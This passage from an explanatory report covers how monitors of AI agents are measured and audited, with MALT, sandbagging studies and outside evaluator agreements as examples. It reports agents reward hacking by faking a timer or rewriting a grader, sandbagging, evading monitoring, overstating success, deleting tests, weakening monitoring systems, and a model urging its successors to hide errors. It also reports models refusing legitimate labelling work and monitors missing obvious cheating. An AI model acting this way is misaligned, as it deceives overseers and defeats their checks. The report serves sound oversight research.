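|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first stage | 80 | about 500,000 | 0.016% |
| Kept by the second stage | 64 | about 500 | 11% |

Staff can read the remaining flags in about 47 hours, but the two stages together have missed 36 of the 100 bad transcripts.

The first stage produces so many false alarms because of the base rate, the share of all outputs that are in fact unacceptable. If b is the base rate, c the share of bad outputs that the checker catches and f its false alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is:

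bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

When only 1 in 100,000 transcripts is bad, the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on f, the share of good transcripts the checker flags by mistake. Raising c, the share of bad transcripts it catches, from 80% to 100% would add only 20 correct flags to the roughly 500,000 it already raises. Lowering f from 5% to 0.5% would remove 450,000 false ones. If 5% of transcripts were bad, 46% of the original checker's flags would be correct.

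The last row of the table assumes that the two stages make independent errors. In practice, when the first stage flags a good transcript, the second often will too. If the second stage kept 2% of the false flags instead of 0.1%, staff would receive 10,000 false alarms. A developer should therefore measure the second stage on transcripts that the first has flagged, not on ordinary traffic.

### Why misses are harder to count

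Staff can estimate the number of false alarms by reading a random sample of the flags. Misses are harder to count, because the first stage's 20 misses are somewhere among 9.5 million unflagged transcripts. Rechecking a random 5% of these, as OpenAI does with some of its traffic, takes 475,000 checks and covers on average one of the 20 misses, which the recheck may also miss. Even with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the recheck would also flag about 475 good transcripts, which somebody would have to read.

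A developer can find more misses by sampling more heavily where they are likely. Suppose that 12 of the 20 misses are among the 100,000 unflagged transcripts with the highest suspicion scores. Rechecking half of those and 4% of the rest would take about 426,000 checks, fewer than before, and would include about six misses on average instead of one. To estimate the total, the developer would count each miss found in the high-scoring group as 2 and each miss found in the rest as 25. This method doesn't help with bad transcripts that the checker scored close to zero.

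Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that rechecking transcripts one by one misses failures that are visible only across several transcripts, no matter how many are rechecked.

If a developer tightens its monitoring and alarms drop by half, its agents may be misbehaving less or hiding their misbehavior better. The economists Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, model agents that can hide misconduct and alter records. In their model, when auditing is stronger, the violations it fails to deter are better hidden.

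### When a test finds nothing

Sometimes a check finds no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is the solution of:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three: after n trials without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the rate could still be 1%. To show that fewer than one transcript in 100,000 is bad, somebody able to recognise every bad transcript would have to examine about 300,000 and find none.

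By the same rule, a checker that catches all 60 test cases may still miss 5% of such cases. The LessWrong post *Releasing benign trajectories for MonitoringBench* provides 550 harmless agent runs for measuring false alarms. A checker that flags none of them could still have a false alarm rate of about 0.55%, or about 55,000 false alarms in the opening example.

With very few trials, the approximation is inaccurate and the developer has to solve the exact equation. In Anthropic's blind test, the investigator identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. A method that missed 63% of saboteurs would still find all three one time in twenty. By the same standard, the false alarm rate could be as high as 78%.

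The trials also have to be independent and resemble the situations the developer cares about. A developer may learn little more from three hundred variations on one scenario than from a handful of different scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which the company amended six days after publication, now warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

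### How alarms accumulate over a long run

False alarms build up over a long run. If a checker wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps, a run of 1,000 harmless steps has a 63% chance of triggering at least one alarm. To keep that chance to 5%, the checker would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless step in 20,000.

This calculation again assumes independent errors. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* gives the range without that assumption. If the rate per step is p and the run has n steps, the rate per run lies between p and np, capped at 100%. It is close to p if the same runs cause all the false alarms, for example because one project uses a tool that the checker always flags. A developer can't work out the rate per run from the rate per step, so it has to count flagged runs.

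A checker also gets ten chances to catch an agent that takes ten bad steps, so it may have a high detection rate per run even if its rate per step is low.

### METR's labelled transcripts

To measure a monitor's errors, a developer needs transcripts with trustworthy labels. METR's *MALT* (2025) describes a public attempt to supply them. METR had begun using language models to look for misconduct in its own evaluations but had no labelled data to test them on. The dataset has 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks.

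METR collected examples of two main kinds of misconduct. Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. METR found 103 natural examples by looking into odd scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and using automated classification. People reviewed every example. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. METR found almost no natural cases, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks or hold back. Claude often mentioned these instructions in its chain of thought, so a second model rewrote those passages, changing "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task".

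People reviewed 1,014 of the harmless transcripts. Another 8,229 are only presumed harmless, and METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. Even a perfect checker would appear to have a false alarm rate of about 6% on these, because it would flag the mislabelled transcripts. METR therefore tested its monitors only on transcripts that people had reviewed.

The monitors read each transcript in pieces, with the opening messages repeated for context, and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 10. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false alarm rate of about 5%. At that rate, its best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. Hiding the chain of thought from the monitors reduced detection of sandbagging. It made little difference to detection of reward hacking, although few examples were available for that comparison.

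Some of the misses were obvious. In one run, an agent had to make a program faster. It replaced the clock function so that the scoring program would measure a thousandth of the real time, and described this in a code comment. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 and praised its "valid algorithmic optimizations".

### The rerun with newer models

A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated METR's tests in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* They used GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano from the original study and added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false alarm rate, the strongest models caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. All of them recognised one case in which OpenAI's o3 had rewritten the function that graded its work so that every submission would pass.

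The improvement in detecting reward hacking may not come from newer models. According to OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, GPT-5, which was already METR's best monitor in 2025, caught 98% in the rerun. There are only about a hundred natural examples, so a different selection of transcripts could explain much of the difference. METR has also published only part of the dataset.

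Detection of sandbagging barely improved, and both figures come from fairly easy cases, because the agents had been told to sandbag and often said they intended to. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, in which one team trained models to underperform and another team could not reliably tell them from normal models. METR warns that realistic sandbagging may be impossible to detect from a transcript, because it can look just like the work of a weaker model.

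Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the transcripts. A different prompt might have worked, but the researchers kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. A developer that uses a model as a checker has to decide how to count refusals. If the software records a refusal as "no problem found", every refusal on a bad transcript becomes a miss.

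Hall and Thompson conclude that such checkers are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but not yet a feasible way to catch nearly every case. OpenTools gives a figure of 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a ratio that depends on the base rate. At a 5% false alarm rate, roughly 3% to 4% of transcripts would have to be bad to produce that ratio, which is thousands of times the share in the opening example.

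### Estimating how common misconduct is

To estimate the base rate, a developer doesn't need to know which flags are correct. The share of transcripts that a checker flags, s, equals bc + (1 − b)f. Solving for b gives:

b = (s − f) / (c − f)

Suppose a checker, as before, catches 80% of the transcripts that have the problem and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. If it flags 90 of 1,000 transcripts, the estimated base rate of the problem is (0.09 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 5.3%.

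The method fails when misconduct is much rarer than false alarms. In the opening example, the checker flags 5.00075% of all transcripts. If the developer had measured the false alarm rate as 4.9% instead of 5%, the formula would give an estimate of more than 13,000 bad transcripts, rather than 100. Hall and Thompson's conclusion therefore applies best to fairly common misconduct. For rare misconduct, staff have to confirm the flags themselves.

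Developers already use checkers to correct their models' scores. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes a judge that read 500 coding runs which had passed their tests. It flagged 24 of them, or 4.8%, as reward hacking. Counting these as failures lowered the model's score from 70.2% to 66.9%. A judge with a 5% false alarm rate would have flagged about 25 runs even if every one had been honest. But the flags fell on only 10 of the 89 tasks, and some of the agents had written that they had found the answer, so many of the flags are probably right. The corrected score still does not account for any cheating the judge missed.

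In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of them, and of agents overstating their success in about 2%. In one case, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted a test that it could not convert. If a behavior occurs in 2% of sessions, a checker that wrongly flags even 2% of the other sessions would roughly double the apparent total.

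### Planted cases, replays and human labels

A developer can also plant misconduct in ordinary transcripts, so that it knows the right answer without asking anyone. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted failures such as exposed passwords and unwanted deletions into real coding sessions. It then had models rate the severity of the failures in 2,904 transcripts. Planting is the easiest way to measure a miss rate for rare misconduct, because the developer can make as many cases as it needs. The measured rate applies only to the kinds of misconduct the developer planted.

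A checker may also learn to recognise planted cases by their writer if one model writes all the bad transcripts and another writes all the good ones. The harmless runs for MonitoringBench come from Claude Opus 4.5, which also produced the corresponding attacks, and they cover the same 116 tasks with the same frequency.

Replaying a real incident tests a checker on misconduct that actually happened. A replay can also test the whole response, including whether an alert reaches anyone in time, and OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident did part of this. But one incident counts as roughly one trial, however many transcripts it contains, and the developer may have adjusted the checker to it. *How good are slop-vestigators?* describes a related test, in which AI investigators try to recover the findings of a human report from a fixed record. The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 51.5%,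 although it sometimes handed over to Opus 4.8 partway through. GPT-6 Astra scored 38.4%, partly because it was worse at choosing which findings to include. A live investigation would be harder in at least one way, because the investigator would also have to notice when records were missing.

Human relabelling is the only one of these methods that can measure errors on ordinary traffic. People read a random sample of transcripts, preferably without seeing the checker's verdicts, and the developer compares the two sets of labels. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the first mistake in worked solutions to mathematics problems. On an existing human-labelled set, Claude located 85 of 100 mistakes exactly and correctly passed 97 of 100 sound solutions. Theron then checked 30 of the study's own solutions without seeing Claude's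 verdicts and agreed with Claude on 28. That is 93%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 98% because the sample was small.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. Redwood Research's *Research sabotage in ML codebases* reports a test in which people had two hours to look for sabotage planted in research code. They scored 0.68 on AUROC, the chance of rating a random bad case as more suspicious than a random good one, while the best AI reviewer scored 0.77. If the sabotage had been real, these people's labels would have been a poor standard for judging the AI.

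A sensible programme measures the miss rate with planted cases, the false alarm rate with relabelled traffic, and alert speed with replays. The developer should report the three results separately, because a single average would hide which of them was poor.

### Turning scores into alarms

Error rates measured on one kind of transcript may not hold on another. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined eleven public datasets on reward hacking and tested six models as detectors on six of them. The best had an AUROC of 0.962. But with the same threshold throughout, the four strongest of the detectors that covered all six datasets were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two sets of agent transcripts, one of which was MALT, and their detection rates were about 25 to 28 points lower. The datasets differ in many ways at once, so the comparison can't show what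 caused the drop.

A threshold that suits one model can also be wrong for another. At a suspicion threshold of 50 out of 100, GPT-5 Nano flagged 35% of the harmless items in RH-Detect, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 2.2%. Apollo Research likewise found that Gemini 2.5 Flash tends to judge more harshly than Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models. A developer who replaces a checker's model therefore has to set the threshold again.

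*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* describes a way to set an alarm threshold that limits false alarms with a known level of confidence. The developer scores a set of independent harmless runs, records the highest score in each, and sets the threshold at the highest of these scores. With 59 runs (the rule of three gives roughly 60), the developer can be 95% confident that no more than 5% of new harmless runs from the same source will exceed the threshold. With 93 runs, the developer could use the second-highest of these scores instead, which catches more misconduct. The procedure sets no threshold if there are too few runs. This happened in one of the paper's four tests, which had 23 independent harmless cases when even a 10% limit requires 29.

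In another of these tests, the average was misleading. A monitor for agents that encounter hidden malicious instructions had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 bad cases at the threshold chosen for a 5% false alarm rate. Other monitors in the same test, set for a 10% false alarm rate, produced false alarms in 19% to 20% of new cases because the cases used to set the threshold were not representative enough. In the remaining two tests, monitors set for a 5% false alarm rate caught 64% and 72% of bad cases.

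A developer can also start from the number of outputs its staff have time to read, and have them review that many of the most suspicious ones. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, work out what remains. If a share π of all answers is wrong, staff review a share m, and the review catches a share R of the errors, the error rate among the unreviewed answers is:

π(1 − R) / (1 − m)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and staff can review 50. If those 50 include 30 of the errors, 70 remain among the 950 unreviewed answers, an error rate of 7.4%. If a better score selects 40 errors for review, the rate falls to 6.3%. No score could bring it below 5.3%, because 50 reviews can catch at most 50 errors.

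Gulati and Wunder compared two ways of choosing which mathematics answers to review. One used the probability that a judge model gave to "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether an answer was correct, and the other used a probe on the judge's internal state. With 5% of answers reviewed, the probe caught more of the errors in all six experiments, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. In one experiment, the two methods' AUROCs did not clearly differ, yet the probe caught 9.3 points more of the errors. AUROC averages performance over every possible share of answers reviewed, including shares too large for any developer to review. The probes did worse when trained on one set of problems and used on another, so Gulati and Wunder advise developers to revalidate a score after any change to the model, the data or the way the model runs.

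The right number of alarms also depends on what the system does with them. Theron inserted a confidence rating into models' solutions at the point of their first mistake, and models went on to correct 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more of them when the rating was low than when it was high. Inserting the same low rating after a correct step made models abandon sound reasoning and lowered the share of problems they solved by up to 22.8 percentage points. So a false alarm can turn a right answer into a wrong one if alarms automatically make an agent redo its work.

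## How outside auditors examine a developer's own checks

An outside auditor can run new tests on a developer's model, or can test the developer's claim that its own checks work. If a developer claims that its monitor would detect a coding agent copying customer data, testing the agent shows only whether it tends to copy the data, not whether the monitor would detect it.

### Testing the model afresh

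In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own tests on models the other had already released. They used the ordinary API, with some external safeguards relaxed so that these wouldn't interfere with the tests. Both companies published their results that August. Anthropic rated OpenAI's o3 as at least as well behaved overall as its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in its tests for made-up facts.

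A rival has good reason to look hard for faults, and its tests may cover problems that the model's developer never thought of. But neither company examined the other's monitors, training records or release decisions, so the exercise gave no evidence about whether those worked.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees outside assessment as a complement to internal checks, not a replacement for them. It thinks outsiders are particularly useful in highly specialised or classified subjects, where a developer may lack the data or expertise to write a good test.

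Fresh tests have limits, however. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that results become less accurate as evaluators move from single models to systems of several agents, because more things can vary.

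A model may also behave differently for an auditor than for a customer. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but changed who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but answers tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so an auditor can't rely on the reasoning to reveal the problem.

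Apollo Research (2026) argues that auditors need white-box access, meaning access to a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Outside testers have usually received the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

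### Breaking safety into claims

In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026), Apollo Research proposed organising audits around developers' safety claims. Evaluators with deep access would try to verify or falsify each claim and report publicly. Apollo had scheming in mind, particularly "subversion", its term for a model's attempts to undermine the methods that align or control it or its successors.

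Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that it thinks a developer must be able to make with confidence:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company used it internally.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, somebody would detect it.

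Auditors can disprove the claim that a model never attempted subversion during internal use with a single transcript, but they can't fully verify it however many clean transcripts they read. If they find no attempts, they must also ask whether the developer's monitors would have caught any. The claim therefore depends on the developer's ability to detect subversive reasoning, because a clean record is weak evidence if models can hide such reasoning.

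The claim about training needs different evidence, since examining a finished model doesn't show everything that earned it rewards. Apollo Research proposes a "training-run assessment", in which the assessor examines versions of the model saved during training, its attempts at tasks, the tasks and reward signals themselves, and how the developer responded to warning signs. For example, if a task rewarded agents for switching off a logging program, an assessor could find the task, see how often agents exploited it, and check whether the developer fixed it.

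OpenAI has already published one finding of the kind these audits would look for. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions for its future versions to hide errors and breaches of safety requirements from the user.

### What an auditor asks about a monitor

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, apply Apollo's method to the monitors that watch a company's own agents. Their list of six claims includes coverage of all internal use, the ability to detect a "rogue internal deployment", and whether the monitors deserve trust. A rogue deployment is a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The proposal also deals with whether the company would disclose an incident appropriately. It leaves out sandboxes and other means of containing an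 agent, because it concerns only whether people would notice and report the problem.

An auditor could look for evidence like this:

| Question | Useful evidence | Why the developer's own figure may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Does the monitor cover all use? | A list of agent runs from computing records, compared with the transcripts the monitor received | The figure may leave out whole types of work |
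| Would it detect the conduct? | New planted cases, with records of the alerts and what staff did | The developer may have tuned the monitor on its own cases |
| Can the monitor be trusted? | Tests of the monitor's model, and a second reading of transcripts it passed | The monitor may share the agent's faults |
| Does the company disclose the findings? | The internal incident log, compared with reports to the board and the public | The company chooses which cases to publish |

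To check coverage, the auditor needs a list of runs that doesn't come from the monitor. If computing records show 2 million runs and the monitor received 1.98 million, coverage is 99%. The auditor should then find out where the other 20,000 took place. Scattered logging failures would matter much less than 20,000 missing runs from one research cluster where agents can change the training code. OpenAI's March coverage figure of more than 99.9%, for instance, left out evaluations, where the Hugging Face incident later began.

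To check detection, the auditor can plant cases of misconduct that the developer has not seen. Suppose the developer claims that its monitor catches 95% of such cases. If the monitor catches 45 of 50 planted cases, the auditor could not reasonably reject the claim, because a monitor that really catches 95% would do this badly about one time in ten. If it catches 180 of 200, the detection rate is the same 90%, but a 95% monitor would do that badly less than one time in 200, so the auditor could reasonably reject the claim for cases of this type.

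The test should also cover the human review that follows an alert, which GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes. If reviewers dismiss a correct alert as a false alarm, the company has missed the case even though its monitor flagged it. An auditor who sees only the monitor's scores will overstate how well the whole process works.

Planted cases are less useful for judging whether a monitor can be trusted, because a monitor that protects agents built on its own model could flag an obvious test case and still pass real misconduct. An auditor could have people or an unrelated model reread a random sample of the transcripts the monitor passed. It would be a bad sign if most of the missed misconduct came from agents built on the monitor's own model. The auditor should also find out who can change the monitor's instructions and software, since OpenAI's coding agents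 weakened parts of the company's monitoring system in October.

Disclosure is perhaps the hardest of the four for an outsider to check. The auditor needs the full list of incidents, including those that staff dismissed, because published reports don't show what a company left out. The auditor must also be free to report any discrepancy.

### METR's two investigations in 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed the risk of rogue deployments inside AI companies. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March, according to Pulse Augur's *METR*. METR tested public models and models that participating companies had shared with it. It also used information from the participants, published sources and an exercise in which an evaluator attacked safeguards from inside a company.

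METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means were the harmful actions that agents could carry out, motive was whether they might try, and opportunity was whether they could succeed despite the safeguards. METR concluded that internal agents at the time plausibly had all three. This is a judgement about what could happen, and METR did not estimate its probability by counting rogue deployments.

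A better monitor reduces an agent's opportunity to misbehave, but leaves the agent just as capable of misbehaving and just as inclined to do so. If a company argues that its agents are safe because they have no motive to misbehave, evidence about its monitor won't support that argument, so the auditor has to look at training and behaviour tests instead.

METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face incident on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. Because the attack was over, METR could work from the agents' records. It reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

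METR used AI to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts and listed its own doubts about that analysis. A person can look up whether an agent sent a message, but an agent's motive is harder to confirm because it has to be interpreted. An AI that misinterprets one agent's reasoning may make the same mistake in hundreds of similar cases.

Over three weeks in July and August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring at OpenAI's premises and found flaws. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary.

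### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | The four claims about subversion | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
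| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with a longer assessment intended for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Transluce's work is the most direct audit of a developer's behaviour tests. METR will search the training run for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. This search is a new test that also checks the developer's claim, because any failure METR finds that the monitors overlooked is a confirmed miss. METR originally proposed a broader survey of misalignment. A second assessment, of the monitors themselves, still depended on agreement about its scope.

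Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of Apollo's work as essential to its agreement with OpenAI. Readers need this explanation to tell whether Apollo looked for a problem and found nothing or was unable to look. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. If Apollo removes information, it can explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

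A stricter rule applies to what employees tell Apollo. Apollo can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a weekend, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but not the engineer's account.

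Mowshowitz welcomes the four assessments but considers the assessors' access far below an employee's. They cannot use OpenAI's internal chat, and the company limits whom they can talk to. He also notes that none of the assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

By early December, Apollo had said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers from the group Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. If that happens, the pilot will still show which claims outsiders could not check, provided Apollo uses its right to explain.

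### What auditors need from the developer

An outside auditor may depend on the developer for almost everything the audit requires. UA.News reports that OpenAI's agreement with Apollo covers code, datasets, and training results with the available reasoning and rewards, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold material because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. If the developer picks which training runs an auditor sees, the auditor can extend the findings to other runs only by assuming that they are similar.

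The developer may also supply the computing power. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised its assessors "deep access" to internal models and systems, and its terms for Apollo and Transluce include the tools and computing power needed for independent tests. This allowance affects what an auditor can conclude. If it covers only 3,000 runs, the rule of three means that the auditor can't show that the rate of misbehaviour is below about one in 1,000, however good the tests are.

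Auditors with too many transcripts to read also need a model's help, and that model may be the developer's own. They may have little choice, because a developer may not want its confidential records sent to a rival's model. But if the auditor uses the same model as the developer's monitor, agreement between the two adds little evidence, so people should check the most important findings.

Auditors need people to explain the documents and models they examine. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors "need access to people, primarily". He argued that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. Apollo can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest names. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with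 METR's Hugging Face report, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside collaboration. He thinks the dismissals, whether or not they were justified, could also discourage others from talking.

Chiodo and Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, both worry that auditors who share an office with the developer's employees will find it harder to criticise them.

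Technical arrangements can reduce some of the auditors' dependence on the developer. Brundage and colleagues propose secure test environments that protect the developer's secrets and keep the developer from watching the tests. Otherwise, a developer could train its next model on the auditor's questions. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only with small models that were not in commercial use. Auditors could also compare statistical signatures of the model they tested and the one customers receive to confirm that the models are the same.

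### Four levels of assurance

Because audits differ so much in access and length, Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Their cost estimates are from January 2026 and are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with access to the model's outputs, some internal documents and selected staff | Obvious dangerous abilities and glaring gaps between policy and documents | Gaps between documents and actual practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
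| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with partial access to internal systems, training logs, decision records and staff across the company | Negligence, selective reporting of results and basic control failures | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models and the authority to examine any decision | Most concealment and large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the auditors' own monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
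| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with inspections of hardware and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

AAL-1 and AAL-2 differ mainly in how far the auditor relies on the company's word. At AAL-1, an auditor might read the rule that a failed safety test stops a release and ask a manager whether staff follow it. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat some of the tests and check the release records to see what happened after a failure. An AAL-2 auditor still assumes that the sample is representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone.

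AAL-4 is meant for situations such as a treaty between rival countries, where each side expects the other to cheat. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 was very difficult to achieve and AAL-4 was infeasible when they wrote. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

By these definitions, the mutual testing of 2025 reached at most the technical half of AAL-1, since neither company reviewed how the other was run. METR's Frontier Risk Report fits AAL-1 best. It examined the safeguards around models as well as the models themselves, which is closer to AAL-2, but it covered about a month and relied partly on what participants told METR. The Hugging Face investigation used direct evidence, as AAL-2 requires, but covered only one incident. The test of OpenAI's monitoring also had AAL-2 access, but its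 length and scope were typical of AAL-1.

Apollo's pilot is long enough for AAL-2 and was designed to use much of the right evidence. Whether it reaches that level for any of the four claims depends on how much Apollo can see for itself. None of these cases comes close to AAL-3, under which auditors could examine any system or decision they chose.

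## Who chooses, pays and obliges the auditor

Apollo's contract with OpenAI sets the limits on its pilot, because no law obliged OpenAI to let Apollo in. What an auditor can see and publish depends on who appoints it, who pays it and whether anybody can compel the developer to cooperate. This table runs from the least independent examiner to the most:

| Examiner | Who chooses and pays | Access | Who can keep a finding from the public |
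|---|---|---|---|
| The team that built the model | The developer's managers | Best, since the team made the system | The team or its managers |
| An internal audit unit | The company, under the board's authority | In principle, everything inside the company | The board |
| An auditor the developer hires or invites | Usually the developer, though some auditors refuse payment | Whatever the contract allows | The developer, if the contract lets it approve or redact reports |
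| A verifier licensed by the state | Usually the developer, from an approved list | Whatever the licence rules and the contract provide | The developer or the state, depending on the reporting rules |
| The state | The government | Whatever the law lets officials demand | The government |

More independent auditors usually have less access. A state inspector doesn't answer to managers who want to release the model, but can examine only what the law allows and what the inspector's staff can understand.

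### The internal audit unit

Gomez and colleagues propose that a chief audit executive lead the unit and draw up a plan, usually for the next 12 months, for the board to approve. The plan can cover the models, the systems around them and the company's decisions. Auditors might test whether a weapons filter blocks what it should, whether the logs include every agent run, and whether the people with the authority to stop a release had the information they needed.

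Auditing only one of these areas leaves gaps. An audit of the monitoring system can establish that staff would notice a jailbreak, but not how often jailbreaks succeed. An audit of decision-making is cheap and stays valid longest, but it can miss a technical failure. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax. Before its 2017 data breach, Equifax had documented its risks and incident procedures but had not repaired known flaws, which attackers then exploited.

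Because the unit reports to the board, a product manager can't suppress its findings, though the board still can. Outsiders may also dismiss the unit's work as "marking one's own homework". Staffing is difficult too, because the people best able to audit a monitor may have helped to build it and would then need a waiting period before they could audit it credibly.

Gomez and colleagues think a mixed arrangement, in which an internal chief brings in outside specialists, strikes the best balance. Employees can then keep the most sensitive records to themselves, but the specialists may have to rely on what employees tell them. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it worked mainly from the company's answers to a list of detailed assumptions and did not inspect the underlying evidence directly.

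Most industries audit their high-risk areas once a year. Major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so a developer could release three between audits. A quicker, more limited review takes six to eight weeks, so it would fit between two releases.

### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September 2026, six days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking the models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years.

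Anthropic argues for embedding evaluators mainly because access comparable to an employee's lets them observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to staff. They can then check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, which a test of the finished model can't establish. Anthropic chose Accenture partly because the firm knows how businesses use AI in practice. Anthropic stresses that it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

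Accenture also sells services built on those models. In December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic, and the two companies planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A damaging report could therefore cost Accenture sales of its Claude services as well as its evaluation fee. Gomez and colleagues had warned about outside auditors that also sell consultancy, a conflict of interest that financial regulators know well.

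Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before its 2025 deal with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Having both partnerships makes losing Anthropic as a client less damaging for Accenture, but it also gives the firm an interest in businesses trusting AI products in general.

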